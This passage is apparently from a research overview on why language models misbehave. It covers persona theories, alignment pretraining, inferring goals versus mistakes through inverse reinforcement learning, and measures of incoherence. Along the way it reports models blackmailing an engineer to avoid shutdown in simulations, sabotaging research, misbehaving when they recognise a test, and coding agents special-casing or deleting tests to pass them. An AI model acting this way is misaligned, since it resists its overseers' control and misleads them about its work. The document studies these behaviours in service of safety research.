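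- *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread further from tasks the model had learned well. This fits the persona account, since a wrong answer to an easy question is better evidence of bad intent than a wrong answer to a hard one.
- *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models only on stories about human characters, and the Assistant picked up some of their traits. These included arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. The result suggests that networks represent the Assistant and human characters in similar ways, but it's hard to see which character from pretraining would have such a quirk.

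Evidence from inside the networks is more direct. *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), which Marks and colleagues cite, identified the pattern of activity in GPT-4o that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The same pattern was active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters, so the later training seems to have strengthened something the network already had. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in a network's activity corresponding to character traits appear early in pretraining and stay stable. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) likewise found that probes detect emotional content as accurately in pretrained models as in post-trained ones. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

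### Changing what models read about AI

If the Assistant is a character based on pretraining text, changing how AI is described in that text should change the Assistant. Turner and others had raised this idea, and Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of it in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% made-up documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other.

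The models then answered questions that each offered one aligned and one misaligned action, such as accepting shutdown or avoiding it. The team had written the documents to match some of the questions, without using the rest. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pretraining text about AI | Matched questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
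| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The improvement from good examples was large, extended to questions that no document had been written for, and persisted through post-training. After the same post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

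The other half of the prediction was less accurate. Bad examples had a small effect on matched questions and none on the others. After post-training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to remove in post-training. But when they added bad examples only late in pretraining, the harm lasted. Good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment. The team trained each version only once and tested the models on choices between two written options, not as agents.

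Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested agents in the simulations where earlier Claude models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. They suspected that chat-based safety training had not covered such situations, so the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in such stories. In a simulation about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more aligned when the AI in the prompt was named Claude than when it had another name. The researchers then trained models on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

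In another comparison, training a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turned down temptations much like those in the tests reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A smaller dataset, in which the assistant only advised users with ethical dilemmas, worked just as well as a much larger set of transcripts like the tests.

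The persona account would predict this, because good advice and explained values reveal more about a character than a bare refusal does. But teaching a model ethical reasoning could have the same effect without any character. The effect of the name is better evidence for the persona account, although shard theory can explain it too, since Claude's safety training would have strengthened good behavior in contexts that contain its name. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features of the stories matter.

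### What a character leaves out

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the persona explains, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the network is an alien agent with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask and could drop it. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. In between, post-training might add a simple mechanism that chooses between characters.

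Even such a simple mechanism could mislead users. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob would be telling the truth, so someone who checked each character for dishonesty would find none.

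Some AI behavior doesn't resemble that of any character. Assistants have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, then apologized. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limits. On this view, the network is like a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so writes a scientist who gets it wrong. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute if human-like behavior is counted as evidence for it while strange behavior is blamed on the network's limits.

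They also point out that networks have learned chess and Go from scratch by reinforcement learning, with no characters to draw on. The persona account therefore doesn't apply to agents like the cheese-seeking mouse. It may also explain less of a language model's behavior as reinforcement learning takes up more of the model's training. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they had not measured this.

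### Playing a part or reducing surprise

The persona experiments are not evidence that language models minimize free energy through action. A network can play a character just by continuing text as that character probably would, which is what pretraining teaches. To reduce surprise by acting, it would also have to choose outputs for their effect on its later inputs. Pretraining does not reward this, because the network's predictions cannot change the training text.

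A coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues comes closest to the question. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a harmless dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text. It wrote "heads", which meant the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, its pretrained base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

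The pretrained model behaved like a predictor with no preference about the result. The preference appeared only after post-training, so learning to predict text did not produce it. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into text by other speakers, that the network may have acquired preferences of its own, or that it may have learned to tell stories that turn out the way the Assistant would prefer. A supporter of active inference could add that post-training changed the preference distribution. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

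*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* relies on another result, Google DeepMind researchers' finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes behaved badly even when it recognized a scenario as an artificial test. It misbehaved more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or simulation than when it suspected a trap. In one case it noted that the AI in the prompt was about to be deleted and had blackmail material, and wrote, "This perfectly fits the scenario." The post argues that a utility maximizer would want the same outcome however it interpreted the setting, while a predictor continues the most coherent story.

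But an agent that wanted to satisfy its testers would also do what it thought the scenario called for. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the story the same and making the model believe that the testers want good behavior. An agent trying to please the testers should then stop blackmailing, while one completing the story should often continue.

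## Separating an agent's goals from its mistakes

An agent that tries to please its testers but misjudges what they want can behave exactly like an agent that wants something else. Developers need to know which they have, because better information would correct the first but might only make the second more effective. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method for inferring an agent's values from its actions, can tell the two apart only if the observer assumes something about how the agent makes mistakes.

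### One choice, many explanations

If the coding agent special-cases the failed test, its goal may be to pass the test, which makes this a good choice, or to produce working code, which makes it a mistake. The agent may also special-case failed tests out of habit, whatever its goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalize this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which represents its goals, and a planner $p$, which converts any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and carelessness. A planner and reward function fit an agent with policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that, paired with that reward function, fits the agent. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores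 the reward function and always produces $\pi$.

Suppose an observer sees an agent special-case a test and tries to infer its goal. The agent wants either working code, which a proper fix serves best, or a passing test, which special-casing serves best. A planner assigns an action to each goal, so there are four possible planners: one always picks the better action for the goal, one always picks the worse, one always fixes the code and one always special-cases. Two goals and four planners make eight pairs. Four of these pairs lead to special-casing, and each goal appears in two of the four. An observer who began with all eight pairs equally likely therefore still gives each goal a 50% chance after seeing the choice. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) makes the general point that the planner and reward function together contain more information than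 the policy does. In this example, specifying the pair takes three bits and the action supplies one.

Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. The problem is therefore worse than the older ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. If an agent always chooses perfectly, an observer who sees it in enough different environments can work out its reward function, apart from changes of scale that never affect a choice.

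The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function. Any such program also determines the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy alone. But three useless explanations are barely longer than that description:

- The agent has no goals, and its planner just produces the policy.
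- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does, and maximizes it perfectly.
- The agent gets a penalty of 1 for doing whatever the policy does, and is perfectly bad at avoiding penalties.

A sensible explanation of an agent's behavior has to include details such as how strong each bias is and when it appears, so it is probably longer than explanations that leave them out. Even if an observer found the sensible explanation, they could reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of what it is given. This would produce the same behavior and add almost no length, so simplicity can't distinguish an agent's goals from their exact opposites.

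The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make the sensible explanation the shortest to write. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is also a conjecture, supported mainly by how detailed human biases seem to be and by the fact that researchers have long failed to find a simple theory of them. The part about opposite goals doesn't rely on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity can't solve the problem in general.

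### Assuming how the agent errs

In practice, inverse reinforcement learning fixes the planner in advance. The earliest methods, from around 2000, assumed that the agent was optimal. The common maximum-entropy method instead assumes that the agent follows a softmax choice rule, which makes it possible to infer the relative values from the observed choices.

The method works only as well as its assumption about the agent's errors. In the earlier example, finding the cause is worth 0.3 more than special-casing and $\beta = 5$, so the softmax rule predicts special-casing 18% of the time. If the agent consistently misreads one type of error message, it might special-case the test ten times in a row. The softmax rule gives this a probability of about one in 25 million, so the method would wrongly attribute the choices to a preference for special-casing. Observing more choices averages out random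 errors, but it strengthens the wrong conclusion when the error is systematic.

Some researchers have therefore built particular biases, such as excessive discounting of the future, into their model of how the agent plans, and inferred the agent's goals and biases together. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they define what counts as a mistake and observing behavior cannot establish them. People make many of the same assumptions about one another, which would explain why they often agree about what someone wants.

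Researchers can also tell a trained model what to value and observe how it errs, and they can examine its internal activity. The theorem leaves out both methods. They still require assumptions, but they make those assumptions easier to check.

### Fitting goals and errors together

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, infer a language model's goals and its errors from the same choices. Their Preference-Behavior Model assumes that a player in a two-player game values outcomes according to

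$$U = \frac{w_M M - w_I\,|X-Y| + w_E E}{10}, \qquad M = (1-\alpha)X + \alpha Y$$

$X$ is the player's own earnings, $Y$ is the partner's and $E$ is an environmental outcome. The material weight $w_M$ covers both players' earnings, and $\alpha$ is the share of it that goes to the partner. The player dislikes unequal earnings if $w_I$ is positive and likes them if it is negative. The weight on the environmental outcome is $w_E$. The absolute values of the three weights must add up to 1. Without this rule, doubling every weight and halving the consistency of choice would leave behavior unchanged, so no data could separate the size of the weights from the consistency of choice.

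The player can evaluate an action $a$ in situation $s$ in two ways. Full planning adds the immediate change in utility to the discounted value of playing on as well as possible:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta U + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

One-step planning counts only $\Delta U$. Either way, the probability of choosing $a$ is proportional to $e^{\beta q(s,a) + b}$ if the player chose $a$ in the previous round and to $e^{\beta q(s,a)}$ otherwise, where $q$ is the action's value under that kind of planning. The complete rule mixes the two and adds lapses:

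$$P(a \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a \mid s) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a \mid s)\big] + \frac{\epsilon}{11}$$

Five numbers therefore describe the errors: the discount factor $\delta$, the share of one-step planning $\omega$, the precision $\beta$, the tendency to repeat $b$, and the lapse rate $\epsilon$, at which the player picks one of the 11 actions at random. Abels and colleagues estimate these together with the preferences. They start from assumptions that favor good planning and consistent choice, so they attribute behavior to error only when the data support it.

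The games last one to five rounds. In each round, both players get 10 tokens and choose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number is how many tokens they contribute, and each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls short of a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, they choose how hard to exploit a shared stock, which can collapse. A script controls the partner, and the model's prompt states the script's rule.

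A two-round public goods game shows how such choices can separate selfishness from shortsightedness. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner, who always copies the model's previous choice. If we ignore inequality and the environment, a model that contributes a token in round one loses 0.4 immediately but gains 0.8 in round two, when the partner copies it. Contributing in round two brings no later gain.

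| Player | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, plans ahead | Contributes | Keeps everything |
| Selfish, plans one step | Keeps everything | Keeps everything |
| Values both players' earnings equally | Contributes | Contributes |

It takes both rounds to distinguish a generous player from a selfish one who plans ahead. Similarly, in the collective-risk dilemma, even a selfish player should pay 5 tokens to reach the threshold if a shortfall carries a 90% risk of losing everything. If it carries a 30% risk of losing half, the expected loss is only 1.5 tokens, so paying 5 suggests concern for the partner or the environment. Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios for each game so that different motives would often favor different choices.

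Even so, the separation depends on what the utility function leaves out. A model's tendency to repeat its last choice might reflect a preference for keeping its word, but this utility function has no term for that preference, so the repetition counts as a bias. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation does not prove there is only one way to divide preferences from errors.

### Predicting play from instructions and from other games

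The experiments used three open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The researchers wrote 24 persona profiles in plain language, covering combinations of concern for material outcomes, equality or inequality, and the environment. Personas that cared about material outcomes cared about their own, their partner's or both equally. One persona cared about nothing, which left 23 with a definite target to compare with the estimates. The models also played without a persona.

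The estimates broadly followed the instructions, with correlations between target and estimate of 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma. But they barely distinguished personas with a target material weight of one third from those with one half, whose estimates averaged 0.47 and 0.48. When the persona cared only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. The models may have pursued the goal less faithfully in the common-pool dilemma. Restraint in that game can also protect both the stock and the player's own earnings, which may make it harder to tell from the choices which of the two a player cares about.

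Abels and colleagues then predicted choices in scenarios that they had left out of the fitting. They compared their model with four benchmarks:

- A player that plans optimally for the persona's intended preferences.
- The same preferences, with all the error parameters fitted.
- The same preferences and optimal planning, with only the precision fitted.
- Fitted preferences, with optimal planning and almost no randomness.

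The full model generally predicted better than all four benchmarks. Its advantage over the two that combined intended preferences with fitted errors or precision was statistically significant in every game on all six measures of accuracy. Errors in carrying out the instructions therefore don't fully explain how the AI models departed from them. The AI models also behaved as if their preferences differed somewhat from the ones they were told to have.

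These comparisons are weaker evidence about the individual error mechanisms. None of the four benchmarks combines fitted preferences with an ordinary softmax rule, so the full model's advantage could come mostly from allowing some randomness, with discounting, repetition and lapses adding little.

In a harder test, the researchers used all the parameters fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. They compared this transferred model with a benchmark, a nearly perfect player with the persona's intended preferences. The transferred model predicted the most likely choice more accurately in most comparisons, including every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. It was slightly less accurate in transfers to the common-pool dilemma for Qwen, and from the common-pool dilemma to the public goods game for Muse. It always assigned the actual choices a higher probability,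 but the benchmark was easy to beat on that measure because it almost never varied and therefore assigned almost no probability to any choice it failed to predict.

The collective-risk dilemma was the best source of predictions for all three models. This is good evidence that something stable carries over from one game to another, though the persona's instructions were in the prompt both times. The games also had similar descriptions and the same kinds of outcome, so the result doesn't show that the parameters would predict behavior in a very different task.

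### Stated choices and strategic play

Abels and colleagues also measured preferences with 15 elicitation instruments, which are sets of one-off choices used to study human values. They adapted ten from earlier research and designed five. In some, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In others, it chose between tokens for itself and a benefit to the environment, such as retiring a permit to emit carbon. The instruments had 220 menus in total, and they fitted the same utility function to the answers.

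Without a persona, all three models appeared much more generous in their elicitation answers than in the games. The answers implied that they valued the recipient's earnings about as much as their own, whereas the estimated weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero in every game. The answers also implied more concern for the environment than any of the games did.

Poor planning could have hidden the models' generosity in the games, so the researchers looked at the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for. With the returns from the earlier example, a player who values both sides' earnings equally should contribute everything in that round, and a selfish player should contribute nothing. In all three games, every model earned more for itself in the final round than its elicitation answers predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods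 game.

Planning failure therefore doesn't fully explain the gap, but the gap doesn't establish that the models are selfish. The games told the models that their partner followed a fixed rule, which may have made the partner seem less like a person whose earnings matter. Describing the passive recipient in the elicitation tasks in similarly mechanical terms would test this. Either way, elicited preferences predicted play poorly, much as utilities fitted to forced choices predicted effort poorly.

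### Judging moves by the agent's own map

The other way to add evidence is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except two particular tens, but Bob has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to find out which. It would either calculate the odds from the cards and call when she is likely to win, or use Bob's behavior to judge his hand and call when she is likely to lose.

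This works only if the variables in the code represent what their names suggest. A neural network's internal variables have no names, so researchers have to rely on probes to infer what they represent.

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioral tests with such probes to study GPT-OSS-20B in grid mazes. In the behavioral tests, they rotated and reflected the mazes or swapped the start and the goal, which changes the correct moves but not the difficulty. Performance did not differ significantly, which counts against a simple habit such as always favoring one direction. When a locked door made a key necessary, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. It also tended to pick up keys it didn't need. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs in these mazes, compared with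 75.5% in the same mazes without a key.

Arghal and colleagues used the probes to test whether moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to the agent's own beliefs. At each step, they decoded where the agent seemed to place itself and the goal, then calculated the best moves on that map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of interest in the goal.

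That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is probably weaker than it looks. Averaged over maze sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal in the real maze, so the real maze accounted for the agent's behavior better than the decoded map did. Some bad moves will also make sense on a wrong map by chance, especially in open mazes, where several moves often lead towards a goal. In the most open mazes that had any walls, 88.4% of the errors made sense on the decoded map, compared with only 37.4% in the densest mazes. Comparing these rates with those for scrambled maps would show how much of the match is chance. In early attempts, editing the network's activity changed its moves only when the researchers edited all layers at once, so they have not yet shown that the network uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

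### The belief–action gap

An agent can also act badly when its map is accurate. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in the same model. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in one fixed 9-by-9 grid, which it saw in full at every step. The study covered 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.

Probes gave a probability $q(s)$ to each possible state $s$, meaning the agent's position and whether it had the key and had opened the door. Inverse reinforcement learning, with a softmax rule, gave each state a value $g(s)$ that best explained the agent's actual moves. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the belief–action gap is

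$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

The gap for an action $a$ is the value the agent gives up, by its own estimated beliefs and preferences, when it takes $a$ instead of the best available action. In an example constructed by Okcu and colleagues, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48. If the agent could learn its exact state before choosing, its expected value would be 5.34. The extra 1.39 is the value of perfect information, which the agent loses because of uncertainty and not because of a poor choice.

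Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities for the move the model made when forced to answer at once, and again for the move it made after reasoning in writing:

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of decoded beliefs (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

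After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, even though the decoded beliefs were less sharp. On states held out from probe training, the probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. So the better fit doesn't seem to come from clearer beliefs about the grid. However, the probes read only the last three tokens before the answer, and by then the network may store the position elsewhere or in another form.

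The larger problem is the estimate of what the agent values. On states left out of the fitting, the value model predicted 29.2% of the moves made before reasoning and 45.2% of those made after. Guessing at random among the four directions would get 25%. The gap is zero whenever the value model ranks the agent's actual move highest, so a value model that predicts moves better will tend to produce a smaller gap. Part of the fall in the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268 may therefore come from the better fit rather than better pursuit of a goal. The two averages also come from separately fitted value models, whose units may not be comparable.

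Fitting values to the agent's own moves also brings back the identification problem. If the agent makes the same mistake whenever it reaches a certain corner, the wrong exit from that corner will get a high fitted value, and the mistake won't show up in the gap. Okcu and colleagues therefore describe their result as an inferred preference structure, not the model's true values. In a separate four-room maze, the same kind of value model predicted moves 96.0% of the time when they trained it on the best moves and 45.4% when they trained it on the agent's. The network's activity clearly contains enough information to work out good moves, but this doesn't show that the agent had worked them out.

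### Knowing the answer and choosing another

Other tests in the same study don't rely on the value model. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked. These cases show that a bad move isn't always a sign of missing information. Three examples are too few to show how common this is, and a question can bring out information that the agent didn't use when it moved.

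Okcu and colleagues tracked the model's decisions as they formed by interrupting its reasoning at many points and making it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. They compared 682 earlier changes of preference with the model's answers to six simple questions about its surroundings. An answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these changes. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, the model answered all six questions correctly at the time. Most changes of preference were therefore caused by something other than a change in these basic beliefs.

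The model's written reasoning had more influence on its moves. When the researchers gave the model one grid with reasoning it had written about another decision, it put an average probability of 60–67% on the move that reasoning had led to, and only 13–17% on the move it had originally made in that grid. Adding a single sentence that endorsed its second choice usually made it switch, even when it had been fairly confident. Adding an internal direction associated with a particular move worked in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction. For this model, some poor moves may therefore come from errors in reasoning after it has read the grid correctly, rather than from a different goal.

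### Testing for a wrong goal

To find out why the coding agent special-cased a test, researchers would need to measure its beliefs and abilities as well as its actions. They could give it an outdated test that correct code fails. In a separate run, they would ask the agent whether the test is outdated, and in another, they would have it write the correct code without the test. If it fails either check, the special-casing may be a mistake, and giving the agent the missing information or the correct code should make it special-case tests less often.

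If the agent passes both checks and still special-cases the test, habit may still be the cause. The researchers could then block special-casing and leave other ways to get a passing result, such as deleting the test. An agent that wants a passing result should find one of these, even if it has rarely used it, while an agent with only a habit of special-casing has no reason to look for them.

Researchers should also measure the agent's usual error rates on tasks where its goal is clear, then use those rates when inferring its goal on the task being studied. For instance, if an agent often repeats its last action, a repeated action is weaker evidence of its goal. Probes can add evidence about beliefs the agent doesn't report, if editing what they detect changes the agent's behavior.

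Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because an agent that finds new ways to fake a passing test could, in principle, want working code and plan against that goal. Researchers therefore have to assume that agents don't systematically work against their own goals. This assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality and is safe for most purposes.

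## Systematic and random failure

An agent with a wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time it gets the same task, while an agent that is merely error-prone should fail differently from one attempt to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used repeated attempts to examine whether capable models consistently pursue something their developers didn't intend or take inconsistent actions that serve no goal.

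### The hot mess hypothesis

The idea comes from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher who later co-wrote that paper. His hot mess hypothesis is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, where coherence means pursuing one well-defined goal without distraction. Many stories about dangerous superintelligence assume instead that a very intelligent machine would also be very coherent. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because people, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, change their goals and sabotage their own plans.

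Sohl-Dickstein tested the hypothesis with a small survey of scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 entities: AI models, living creatures, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein warned that intelligent behavior may look incoherent to people who don't understand its purpose. He called the survey a pilot, and it measured only the raters' impressions.

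### Bias, variance and incoherence

Hägele and colleagues replaced impressions with a calculation. Suppose the correct output is 0 and a model answers the same question four times. The bias is the distance from the average output to the target, and the variance is the average squared distance of the outputs from their own average. Together they make up the average squared error, and incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

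$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

| Outputs | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2, 2, −2, 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 1, 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |

Dividing every output by 100 would leave the last column unchanged, because incoherence measures the makeup of the error and not its size.

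For multiple-choice questions, the main version of the measure uses KL divergences instead of squared distances. For coding tasks, a passed test counts as 1, a failed test counts as 0, and the target is 1. If a test passes in a share $p$ of runs, its error is $1-p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its incoherence is $p$. A test that never passes has an incoherence of 0, and one that passes in nine out of ten runs has 0.9.

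### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested the 2025 reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. In the question-answering experiments, the models answered graduate-level science questions from the GPQA dataset and exam questions from MMLU. They answered each question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt. Errors were more incoherent on the questions where the models reasoned longer.

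The coding experiment used the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, with 30 attempts at each and a limit of 250 messages. Incoherence rose with the number of actions the agent took. In the safety evaluations, models answered each question 30 times, on topics such as accepting shutdown or changes to their training. On one question about being disconnected, which the researchers picked as one of the most variable, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt. Incoherence also grew with longer reasoning, but this evidence is weaker because the published multiple-choice results leave out the question sets with no noticeable trend.

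Harder questions require longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain these results. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each GPQA question into those with reasoning longer or shorter than the median. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the longer attempts were much more incoherent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* replies that for some questions, a long argument may be able to make more answers plausible than a short one can, whichever model is reasoning. The split doesn't rule this out.

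Other evidence suggests that length itself isn't the cause. Raising the reasoning budget through the providers' settings slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more. In a test with o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If a model starts with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, its incoherence is 0.8, and averaging 16 answers would reduce it to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. An agent usually can't do this with its actions, because it can't return the world to its earlier state and try again.

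### Imitating an optimizer

In the last experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a program that descends step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The training data contained 20,000 paths, and the models ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

Incoherence rose along the path in models of every size, but it leveled off in the smaller ones once they lost the path and stalled. Bias and variance both fell as models got larger, but bias fell much faster. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

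That conclusion depends on a different kind of variance. The models always chose their most probable token, so a model starting twice from the same point would take the same path. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting points. For example, a model that always stops one unit short of the lowest point ends up on whichever side it started. Its average position across the two sides is exactly on target, so its incoherence is 1, although it makes the same mistake every time.

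### Do larger models scatter more?

On easy MMLU questions, larger models in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families were less incoherent than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence tended to rise with size for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. The hot mess hypothesis had predicted that more capable models would be less coherent, and these results support it only on some of the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

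Even that support may come from how the measure works. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, scored made-up answers with the original code. A model that was right eight times out of nine got an incoherence of 1.000, and one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine got 0.125. Over a set of questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to each question, divided by the number that are wrong.

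Suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each. The weak model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and is right eight times out of ten on each of the others. It departs from its usual answer 10 times and is wrong 60 times, for an incoherence of 0.17. The strong model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and is right nine times out of ten on each of the rest. It departs from its usual answer 9 times and is wrong 19 times, for an incoherence of 0.47. The strong model is more consistent, but its incoherence is almost three times as high.

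Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. Larger models are therefore more consistent overall, though a larger share of their remaining errors may be occasional lapses. This criticism is weaker against the finding about longer reasoning. Accuracy fell on questions with longer reasoning, which by itself should have lowered the score, but the score rose.

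### Why a model might not act as an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, one whose state changes step by step as it writes. Very few dynamical systems optimize anything, so developers have to train a model both to optimize and to pursue the right goal. It is unclear which of the two will be more robust as models grow. Small errors also accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them.

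"The Hot Mess of AI" predicts that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the competent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In its example, an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. A badly chosen training objective could still produce consistent failures, so the paper recommends more research on reward hacking and on specifying goals.

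In the post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM responded that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare among dynamical systems as optimizers, yet training produces them reliably. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this was the point, because developers have to work hard for any such property. He thinks AI companies work to reduce total error and put no real pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. He may be right, but then the rarity of optimizers gives no reason to expect variance to dominate.

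### What the measure leaves out

RobertM's main objection is that incoherence in this technical sense has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as almost perfectly incoherent even though it hardly ever made a mistake, while a broken model that always gave the same output would count as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

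Sohl-Dickstein still thought the nearly perfect model would be reassuring, because any goal it pursued that nobody had trained into it would probably differ between copies and change over time. The experiments support the claim about copies better than the claim about time, because they compared separate runs and did not track whether errors within one run served the same goal. An agent could adopt a different wrong goal in each run and pursue it competently until the run ended.

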